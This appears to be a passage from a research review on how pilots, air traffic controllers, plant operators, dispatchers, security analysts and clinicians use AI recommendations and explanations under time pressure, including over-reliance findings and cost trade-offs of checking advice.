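The weight a pathologist gives the AI's advice ranges from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). If a pathologist first estimated 20%, the AI estimated 40% and the pathologist settled on 30%, the weight is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017). More experienced participants gave the advice less weight, by about 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale of experience.

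An increase of 0.06 is small and isn't necessarily bad. When two independent estimates are about equally good, it is sensible to average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimate when doing so made their own worse. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation, since a pathologist's estimate of the same image probably differs a little after two weeks, and no group repeated the task without AI.

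Another risk is that an expert and an AI make similar mistakes, and the expert may take their agreement as confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate when it was close to their own wrong one. The countdown weakened this tendency, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite. Perhaps hurried pathologists relied on the advice whether or not it matched their own view. However, when two estimates are close, it is hard to measure how much each contributed to the final answer.

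The AI's estimate always came with an explanation: pictures of the cells it had classified most confidently, and optional coloured dots on the cells it had detected. As with the alien puzzles, the experiment therefore shows how people use advice with an explanation, but not what the explanation added. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown.

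### Why explanations go unused

Greinecker's (2025) master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, compared AI suggestions with and without explanations under a time limit. In an online experiment, 239 people looked at *Where's Waldo?* pictures while an AI suggested whether Waldo was there. Some people got only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's confidence, a mock-up of a LIME explanation, or both. Time pressure led to fewer correct answers and more agreement with the AI. The visual explanations made people faster and more inclined to agree, but no more accurate.

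Much of the added agreement came when the AI wrongly said that Waldo was absent. Greinecker compares this to a doctor accepting that a patient has no tumour. Highlights only mark what the AI found, so they can't show what it missed. As in the vehicle experiment with deadlines of 12 and 25 seconds, more information on the screen didn't compensate for having less time.

People may not read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 283 lay people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation. There was no time limit, yet they spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation,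 87% missed the instruction or didn't follow it.

That test exaggerates how much people neglect explanations, because the AI agreed with the participants' answers on that question, which was also the easiest. In general, people spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them. It is often sensible for operators to skip the reasons for an answer they already hold, but an explanation is then unlikely to expose an error they share with the AI.

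When people did read the explanations, they weren't much better at spotting mistakes. Compared with a suggestion alone, participants spent four times as long on one with a text explanation and about twice as long on one with highlights. Text also made them more likely to change their answer when the AI disagreed. But among people with no experience of AI, it persuaded 76.7% to accept right advice and nearly as many, 73.3%, to accept wrong advice.

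The difficulty of the decision also affects whether explanations reduce reliance on wrong advice. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), 200 lay people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. An AI that was right 74% of the time suggested an answer, and half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. A biography counted as easy if most people gave the same answer without AI. On easy biographies, the highlights reduced agreement with wrong advice. This benefit shrank as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones, participants who saw highlights agreed with wrong advice slightly more often than those who didn't.

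In the maze experiments, by contrast, explanations helped most on hard problems. A hard maze still has one definite solution, and confirming it only takes work, whereas a biography that could describe either a surgeon or another physician stays ambiguous however long someone looks at it. The highlights show what influenced the AI, which helps only if readers have a good idea of the answer themselves. Explanations therefore seem to help when they make checking easier, but not when readers have nothing to check them against. The evidence from the biographies is fairly weak, since the pattern was significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy.

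Participants in Zhang's and Spillner's studies had no deadline. A deadline would probably increase reliance on wrong advice by making some easy decisions hard. A controller who could normally judge a gap from the radar may have no clear opinion after a one-second look, and so have nothing to compare the explanation with.

On average, adding explanations to AI advice improves people's performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between options. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one point.

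The average gain may be overstated. It was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag's analysis measures overall performance, so a small average gain could combine a useful gain when the advice is right with a loss when it is wrong. The analysis also doesn't separate hurried decisions from unhurried ones.

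### What countermeasures cost in seconds

Designers have several ways to make people think before they accept advice, and most of them use up part of the time budget.

| Countermeasure | Evidence of benefit | Time it takes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Over-reliance of 44% instead of 59% in timed puzzles | 14 seconds more per puzzle | Sticking to a wrong first answer |
| Forced pause | Less over-reliance in an untimed experiment | The length of the pause | Rejecting more right advice |
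| Showing advice selectively | Better decisions in two prediction tasks | None | No help when the operator needs it |
| Explanations that are quick to verify | Less over-reliance in mazes | Reading time and one check | Checking something that doesn't settle the matter |

In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people took about a third longer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. If the same proportion held for the 12-second decision used earlier, answering first would use 4 of the 12 seconds. With a four-word explanation, the operator would then have 2.5 seconds to check the advice instead of 6.5. An experienced controller may already have a landing order in mind when the advice appears, and would lose much less time.

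The benefit of answering before seeing the AI's advice also depends on the person. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised accuracy from 55% to 70% in the group that over-relied more. The other group gained no accuracy and lost time. How much people over-relied in the first half of a session predicted how much they did in the second, so simulator training could identify the operators who would benefit.

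Forced pauses delay the advice or its explanation so that people think for themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which pauses and similar measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

A pause can fit into time that people would otherwise leave unused, as Haduong and Smith's participants did when they answered in 20 of their 30 seconds. A 12-second decision rarely leaves time to spare. A designer could instead delay only the "accept" button for a second or two and keep the advice and radar visible, so that the operator can check the advice during the delay. This approach still needs testing, and delaying the button would be dangerous in an emergency such as a TCAS command.

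Withholding advice saves operators the time it takes to read it. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Noti and Chen in which people saw an AI's advice only when it was more likely to be right than they were, and this improved their predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The system must be able to predict when it is likely to be wrong, which is hardest in unusual conditions. If the system takes a while to determine whether to withhold advice, the operator also has less time to decide alone.

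Withholding advice can make people trust it more when it appears. Without time pressure, participants who saw the AI's advice on only some puzzles over-relied on it more than those who always saw it. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference, perhaps because over-reliance was already high. But people without AI scored only 0.51 under time pressure, so withholding even mediocre advice could have made answers worse.

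Explanations that operators can verify quickly, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast", work best when time is short. But confirming an explanation doesn't necessarily show that the recommendation is the best option. In the alien puzzles, participants could easily confirm that an inferior medicine was permissible, and some probably stopped there without looking for a better one. Similarly, a controller might confirm that BAW412 is fast but overlook a strong headwind unless the display shows it.

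### When it is better not to check

It can make sense to follow advice without checking it. In the alien puzzles, someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 0.70 in a few seconds per puzzle, while participants under time pressure who saw the advice immediately took 41 seconds to score 0.74. The copier would have an over-reliance of 100% but would earn by far the most points in a long queue of aliens.

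Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong, how good the check is and what each kind of error costs. The earlier example of 1,000 urgent decisions treated all errors as equally harmful. In a more realistic comparison, the expected costs are:

following: w × H

checking: w × (1 − c) × H + (1 − w) × r × R + t × L

Here *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, and *H* is the harm from acting on wrong advice. The check catches a share *c* of the wrong advice, but also leads the operator to reject a share *r* of the right advice, with harm *R* each time. It adds a risk *t* of acting too late, with harm *L*. Checking is better when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

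w × c × H > (1 − w) × r × R + t × L

Suppose that acting on wrong advice and acting too late each carry a penalty of 100 points, for example because two aircraft come dangerously close. Rejecting right advice carries a penalty of only 10, because it causes a delay. The check catches half of the wrong advice and makes the operator reject 2% of the right advice. The last column shows how much checking can increase the risk of acting too late before it becomes worse than not checking.

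| Share of advice that is wrong | Cost of following | Cost of checking, without lateness | Highest acceptable risk of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.25 | Checking never pays |
| 1% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5 | 2.69 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 20 | 10.16 | 9.8% |

If 5% of the advice is wrong, checking it is worthwhile when the check makes the operator late once in 100 decisions, but not when it does so three times in 100. A shorter explanation can therefore make checking worthwhile by reducing late actions, even if the AI is wrong just as often. If 1% of the advice is wrong, even one late action in 100 is too many, and the operator should follow the advice at once.

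A check's quality matters as much as its speed. A check catches almost no errors if it only repeats evidence the computer has already used, as the Patriot crew's did. Even without a useful check, the crew was wrong to follow the computer, because they could have held fire. When operators can safely wait or break off, for example by aborting a landing, the comparison should also include the downsides of doing so.

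An operator with 12 seconds can't work any of this out. Developers can estimate the numbers in simulator trials with planted errors. They can then teach operators which recommendations to follow immediately and which to check, with separate rules for conditions where the system is less reliable.

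## What studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and control-room staff show

Most experiments on wrong advice tested lay people on puzzles. Professionals know more about the decision and often have a plan before the system offers one, so they may use explanations differently. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulators, with small groups. Several of these studies recorded only what professionals liked, which can differ from what improves their decisions.

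### Finding a runway for a damaged aircraft

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner lists runways for an aircraft in trouble, starting with the least risky. It searches thousands of possible paths and estimates the risk of each from the damage, the weather and the runway, without machine learning. In 2010, Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues tested it with five teams of professional airline pilots in a full-motion simulator (*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*). Each team flew 16 runs over two days. A few minutes into each run, the simulator simulated damage to a wing or part of the tail, and the crew had to choose a runway and fly there, with no fixed deadline.

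The planner produced its list in under six seconds. Its only explanation was a two-letter code for each main risk, such as RL for runway length. For comparison, crews sometimes got a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length.

In a few very difficult cases, crews with the plain list took more than 20 minutes to decide, while crews with the planner took four to five. In mild weather, the planner brought no measurable improvement, because the best choice was usually a large airport nearby that was easy to find. The pilots still preferred the planner in all conditions and felt it reduced their workload. Meuleau and colleagues call many of their results anecdotal because the samples were small and the pilots got to know the scenarios.

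The codes may have been too short, since a code can name a risk without showing whether it is 5% or 50%. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) report that many pilots in the simulator preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better wind and weather. Those who chose a worse site for its longer runway tended to crash. To show how large the risks were, they added a risk figure to some recommendations and a figure with reasons to others. In a simple test with 12 commercial pilots, the amount of explanation affected trust.

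A more realistic NASA experiment also measured what pilots did. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots, nearly all with over 10,000 flying hours, to act as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, the pilots used a later version of the planner to divert six aircraft under time pressure. The planner gave some recommendations without explanation, some with the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and some with both that figure and the reasons behind it. The best available chance was at least 80% for half of the aircraft and 65% or less for the others.

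The table shows how often pilots looked for a different airport.

| | Recommendation only | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Without the probability, pilots searched equally hard for alternatives for high-risk and low-risk aircraft, so they apparently couldn't tell which were in more danger. With it, they searched less for the low-risk aircraft. In a scenario with three aircraft of each kind, they would look for alternatives for about 3.4 aircraft instead of 4.4. Adding the reasons made no further difference to how much they searched, although trust was highest when the display included them. For an operator with several urgent decisions, one well-founded probability may therefore provide most of the benefit of a longer explanation.

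Pilots also checked the weather and approach charts behind the recommendation less often when they got an explanation, in 28–44% of cases with either kind of explanation and 62–65% without. Less checking saves time if the system is right, but Sadler and colleagues didn't deliberately include any wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether the pilots would have missed errors. Explanations had no significant effect on how often pilots agreed with the system, which was already high, although Sadler and colleagues write in the abstract that pilots agreed more with explanations.

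### Supporting the pilot's own reasoning

When an AI explains a finished recommendation, the pilot has to reason backwards, checking whether the facts support it. Some researchers prefer to help the pilot reason forwards, from the facts to a decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 32 professional pilots, who used a tablet beside a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320.

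All the pilots could see a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. Each of four groups of eight pilots used a different version:

- The baseline version showed only the table, once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights marked any value that fell short of the system's criteria.
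- The continuous version never recommended an airport, but showed highlights throughout the flight, so pilots could prepare for an emergency.
- The combined version showed highlights throughout the flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

The system ranked airports with a formula the researchers had tuned by hand. The formula had so many criteria that pilots would find its results about as hard to trace as a neural network's.

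Every pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's suspected heart attack and the closure of Hamburg Airport, in that order. The researchers set no deadlines, so any time pressure came from the events themselves.

The Hamburg scenario tested over-reliance. The system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover was filling up. The system didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what its table showed. The table below shows how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic, and how much faster each group decided after the engine failure.

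| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Pilots over-relied on the AI despite their professional experience, and did so significantly more with the recommendation version than with the baseline (p = 0.02). Two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

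It is less clear that continuous support is safer than a recommendation. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises the experiment as showing less over-reliance with continuous hints, but Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the baseline. If the two versions were equally risky, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six to four in that direction about 30% of the time.

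The highlights could also mislead pilots. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they also judged the runway safe. The highlight correctly showed that Berlin had missed one of the system's criteria, but the red made a small problem look serious.

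In the heart attack scenario, where every minute mattered, pilots with the recommendation version were no faster than those with the plain table. Nearly all the pilots chose Casablanca, the closest airport, which they could find by quickly checking the distances. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with the recommendation alone, but this result is uncertain (p = 0.073; 95% confidence interval from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster). Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca during the cruise, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots with the recommendation alone first had to check it.

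Preparation helped less in the other two emergencies. Crews deal with an engine failure before they choose an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved, so the pilots had to look at the options again. When Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they needed to find a convenient airport near the destination.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was the quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. The baseline version, which had no AI, also offered that overview. Seventeen pilots liked or wanted recommendations, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Every pilot accepted the highlights.

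The pilots' questions also suggest what an explanation should cover. Only three wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach or the fuel figure counted the final reserve. These answers don't change from flight to flight, so pilots could learn them in training rather than in an emergency.

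From 29 September to 30 October 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested AIR-DA, a cockpit assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, with 21 commercial pilots. AIR-DA helped them follow air traffic control instructions on the ground, make decisions in cruise and prepare for landing (DLR, 2025). Each pilot went through three flight situations, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers recorded gaze, workload, situation awareness and decisions, and asked how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

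*Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, a later notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, says the team was still evaluating the data. Comparing flights with and without AIR-DA can show whether the assistant as a whole helps. To measure the effect of its explanations, the researchers would also need to vary them.

### Advice in the controller's own style

When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, a controller can usually separate them safely in several ways. Controllers differ in which aircraft they prefer to turn and how much room they leave. A system could explain why its solution differs from the controller's, or it could propose the one the controller would have chosen, which leaves less to explain.

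The European project MAHALO compared these approaches. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent in 18 short simulations, each with one conflict between two aircraft. Only the approaching aircraft limited their time to respond.

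The agent's advice followed the controller's own habits, the habits of the whole group, or a program designed for safe separation with small detours. It also came with one of three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed only the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third also stated the system's target distance between aircraft in text.

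The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on response time, workload, agreement or any other measure. Where there was a trend, controllers responded less favourably when given more explanation.

Matching the advice to the controller's own style gave mixed results. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with optimised advice than with personal advice. In the other, the type of advice had no clear overall effect on agreement. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal advice than with optimised advice, and in the other they liked both better than group advice. Controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in only one of the four scenarios. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the Italian results don't support such a general claim.

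Each controller solved every conflict only six times, and most varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance. The solutions were too few and too inconsistent to train a reliable model of each person, so the researchers based the personal advice on whatever patterns they could find.

The optimised advice also differed between the countries. The controllers' usual minimum separation between aircraft is 5 nautical miles. In Italy, the advice targeted about 7 miles and came early, while in Sweden it targeted more than 10 and came later. Controllers responded better when the target was close to the separation they normally keep.

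The explanation made this difference easier to see. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the system's target typically left the target unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then agree with it less often. But because the researchers planted no errors in the advice, the experiment can't show whether the controllers' changes made the traffic safer or merely more familiar.

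An earlier experiment tested a much closer match. According to Westin and colleagues, Hilburn and colleagues showed 16 controllers replays of their own solutions, disguised as a system's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded faster. It needed hardly any explanation, which is useful when time is short.

However, a system that copies an operator's habits will also copy the bad ones. Its agreement would then look like a second opinion without being one, much like the AI estimates that confirmed pathologists' errors. It seems safer to let controllers set the separation they prefer while the system optimises the rest, and Westin and colleagues suggest investigating such a compromise. It would remove a common source of disagreement without training the system on each controller's past decisions.

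### What controllers want to see

Experienced controllers often say they want less explanation. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, part of the European project ARTIMATION, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 people solutions to conflicts between aircraft. According to the methods section, 11 were experts, mostly instructors, and 10 were students about to start work, but the abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students.

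Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied a solution for 30 to 60 seconds before drawing their own. There were three displays:

- The plain display showed the new routes, the instructions to give and how close the aircraft would come.
- The heat map added coloured areas showing where each aircraft could or couldn't safely fly.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

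All the experts preferred the plain display because, they said, it was clearer and let them decide faster. They also worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar and that the storyboard would take up their attention. Six of the ten students also preferred the plain display, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Participants expected the fuller displays to be more useful in training or planning.

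These results show preferences. The experiment wasn't designed to confirm that the plain display was faster, since everyone had to look at a solution for at least 30 seconds. Familiarity may also have influenced the experts, who use similar displays at work. Their brain activity suggested a more favourable reaction to the storyboard than their answers did, but the difference wasn't significant.

The plain display also showed the predicted smallest distance between the aircraft along with its recommendation, and a controller can check that prediction. The experts' choice is therefore evidence for a short explanation on the radar more than for no explanation.

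Controllers can learn a lot from a simple display when they have time to watch. In the think-aloud study by Procter and colleagues, described earlier, circles around the relevant aircraft helped controllers see why the agent Hawk was too cautious. But the circles didn't help them work out why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. The circles showed what Hawk was considering, but not the rule it applied.

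Understanding an agent could also reduce trust in it. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent as it repeatedly failed to plan early. This lower trust may be justified, and it is useful for controllers to learn about such a weakness before working with the agent. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers only watched simulated traffic, without having to accept or reject instructions before a deadline.

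*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control (2026)* describes a replay that lets instructors and controllers move back and forth through every conflict the agent found and the strategy it chose. The developers intend it for reviews after a simulation, because they judge that so much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

### Alarms, emergency calls and security alerts

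In a chemical plant, one fault can set off a series of alarms, and the operator has to find the cause while more alarms go off. An explanation of what caused the alarms could save the operator more time than a justification for a single recommendation.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had to select alarms from a list and work through on-screen procedures. Another group also had an AI panel that named the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and gave a short version of the procedure.

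The panel gives an earlier warning, a diagnosis and a shorter text to read, so a difference between the groups wouldn't show which of these had helped. A group that got the early warning but no diagnosis would show more clearly what the explanation contributes.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment on a similar simulated plant, in which four groups of 23 people had different levels of support. It separates the effect of AI support from the benefits of on-screen procedures and fewer, better-organised alarms. Without that separation, an AI assistant might appear valuable only because the ordinary alarm system is badly designed. Most participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, so any effects may differ for operators who know a plant's usual faults.

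The evidence on nuclear plants mentioned earlier generally supports showing operators more about what automation is doing. But it is about transparency in general, so it doesn't settle whether operators can use the reasons for AI advice during a flood of alarms.

In a Copenhagen trial, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested alerts that came without reasons. A machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. Each minute before someone starts chest compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival. The model flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls, and the researchers showed dispatchers the alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

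Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who didn't. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15), although the model alone detected more of the arrests than unaided dispatchers did.

Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the alert flagged, so believing every alert would have raised the recognition rate by less than 10 percentage points. They also had good reason to be sceptical, because only 654 of the 5,242 flagged calls, about one in eight, were confirmed cardiac arrests.

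A few words of explanation might have helped dispatchers tell true alerts from false ones. "Caller describes gasping", for example, would prompt a dispatcher to ask about the patient's breathing. But the trial didn't test alerts that gave reasons, so it can't show that the missing explanation caused the small effect. Twenty-two arrests went unrecognised despite the alert, possibly for other reasons, such as the caller not being beside the patient.

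Security analysts face a similar stream of alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students with IT security backgrounds. Participants decided whether each alert was a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm. They had no stated time limit but took only about 20 seconds per alert.

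| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with a reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The share of correct decisions was 17 percentage points higher with the confidence bar and an optional reason than with the bar alone, and decisions took less than a second longer. This result is encouraging for progressive disclosure. Counterfactuals were about as accurate but took more time and effort. Participants decided fastest with written reasons, but less experienced ones sometimes accepted the reasons uncritically.

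Each participant judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation, and every version included an explanation. Rajhans, who works for a security company, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary. The accuracy figures don't show whether participants rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice.

Another experiment with security alerts did separate the two. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to review alerts about attacks on drones. All had experience with AI, but the researchers didn't recruit them as drone operators. Participants reviewed the alerts after the event, with no stated time limit. Each person judged 20 alerts before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was right for 14 and wrong for six.

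One group got no explanation. Another had a dashboard with feature-attribution charts, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes. A third could ask a language model questions and get answers in plain sentences, based on the same underlying information.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
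| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but mostly by making people follow an AI that was usually right. Someone who copied all of the AI's answers would have been right 70% of the time, almost the same as people who used the conversation. People without an explanation were less accurate because they often rejected good advice, but they were much better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong.

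Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard, 4.10 against 3.90. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made it easier to accept the AI's conclusions without looking at the evidence. Their statistical tests cover all three groups together, so the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the difference between either one and no explanation. A conversation suits a review better than an urgent decision, because the operator has to think of a question, type it and wait for an answer.

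### Minutes, seconds and floods of alarms

The operators in these studies are short of different things. A crew choosing an airport usually has minutes, so it can easily spare the ten seconds it takes to read a 40-word explanation. The harder part is collecting the facts and noticing what the system has left out, such as the traffic at Hanover. A controller separating two aircraft may have less time and has other aircraft to watch. In a flood of alarms, each one may need only a quick look, but there are too many of them. Thirty alarms in five minutes leave ten seconds for each, and reading a 20-word explanation would take half of that.

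| Finding | Diversion | Air traffic conflict | Flood of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing beforehand speeds up the decision | Some evidence, when the emergency fits the preparation | Plausible for conflicts that develop slowly | Plausible for gradual faults |
| A risk figure directs attention to the worst cases | Measured, with six aircraft to divert | Untested | Likely to carry over |
| Advice close to the operator's plan is easier to accept | Some evidence | Measured, with mixed results | Doubtful if the operator has no plan yet |

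Continuous support could also work in a control tower or a plant because it uses the time before a decision. A controller who already knows that a gap is shrinking needs only a brief confirmation. In a plant, a display could show that a pump is weakening before an alarm goes off. But preparation helps little when a valve fails suddenly, just as it helped little when Hamburg closed. A crew that receives a collision-avoidance command has no time to compare options and can rely only on what it learned or noticed beforehand.

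The risk figures from the NASA experiment are the most promising for alarms because those pilots, like operators handling alarms, had more decisions than they could examine closely. Operators could first check the alarms with the most dangerous or least certain causes. But if the system labels a serious fault as low risk, operators will probably look at it less, as the pilots did with low-risk aircraft. A plant trial should therefore include faults with misleadingly low figures and measure how long operators take to find them.

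Operators' preferences carry over less well. Pilots liked the landing planner in mild weather even though it didn't improve their performance in those conditions, and controllers thought a display was faster in a study that didn't test speed. These opinions can reveal practical problems, such as a heat map that covers the radar, but developers need timed trials to find out whether an explanation helps.

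Professionals seem to over-rely on recommendations, as lay people do, at least when the system omits a factor that isn't on the screen. Six of eight airline pilots followed a recommendation without considering the traffic, even though they had no deadline and the researchers had told them what the system left out. A controller or plant operator with ten seconds would have less chance to think of the missing factor. A short on-screen warning, such as "Traffic not included", would take less than a second to read.

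## What studies of emergency and intensive care show

Clinicians can often check advice against evidence the AI doesn't have, because the patient is in front of them. Whether they have time to do so depends on the setting. A trauma team may have two minutes to decide whether a child needs blood, while an intensive care doctor can usually spend several minutes choosing a dose and change it an hour later.

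### Two minutes in the resuscitation room

When a badly injured child arrives at hospital, the team leader decides on treatment using the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested two displays designed to help with this decision. In an online experiment, 35 surgeons, emergency clinicians and intensive care doctors from six US hospital systems judged 12 cases based on real patients. For each case, they decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

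A recorded voice gave the report in 73 to 108 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish. They had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice mentioned them and marked abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display did this and, when the report ended, added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

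The list of findings explains the recommendation by showing the facts behind it. It takes little extra time to absorb because the clinician is hearing the same facts. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right, depending on when they chose them.

| Display | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Findings only | 55% | 65% |
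| Findings and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

When the AI display showed both findings and a recommendation, the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). If 55% of decisions are right without help, about 69% would be right with this display. Showing findings alone did not significantly improve decisions. But results with the two displays didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

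The table gives another reason for caution. The two AI displays were the same until the report ended, yet participants who would later get a recommendation were already doing better, at 64% against 55%, before it could have affected them. Some of the gap arises because people who corrected a mistake after reading the recommendation moved into the last column, but only 16 answers changed this way. Differences between the cases, or chance, may explain the rest.

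In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. They chose about half of their first answers before hearing any findings from the physical examination. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that earlier advice could stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment but would be based on fewer facts.

These timings also show that a simple measure of over-reliance can mislead. Participants saw 71 wrong recommendations and gave the matching wrong answer to 34 of them, an over-reliance of 48%. But in 26 of those 34 decisions, they had picked the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. The AI could have prompted at most eight of the errors, or 11% of the 71 decisions, although its advice may have discouraged some participants from correcting the other 26.

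Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve had ignored them. Some worried about legal trouble if they overruled the system. In an earlier survey of 19 doctors at the main hospital, 17 wanted to see the recommended treatment and 15 wanted the patient information behind it, but only three wanted details of how developers had built the model. Training could cover those details for the few who want them.

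The deadline was fairly mild, since participants ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions. They also had no team to lead while deciding. Evidence from real resuscitations is even scarcer. According to *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, most of the trauma models it cites predict who will die or need a transfusion, and the studies didn't measure whether the models help during treatment.

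### Warnings during surgery

Prescience, a machine-learning system from the University of Washington, warns anaesthetists up to five minutes before a patient's blood oxygen falls, which gives them time to prevent it. *Future perspectives of higher standards for trauma teams' organization, support, and evaluation* describes how the system continuously updates a risk score and shows the reasons for it. The developers trained it on minute-by-minute records from about 50,000 operations. Anaesthetists weren't satisfied with a prediction alone and, the University of Washington reports, told the developers, "We want to know why," so the developers added the reasons.

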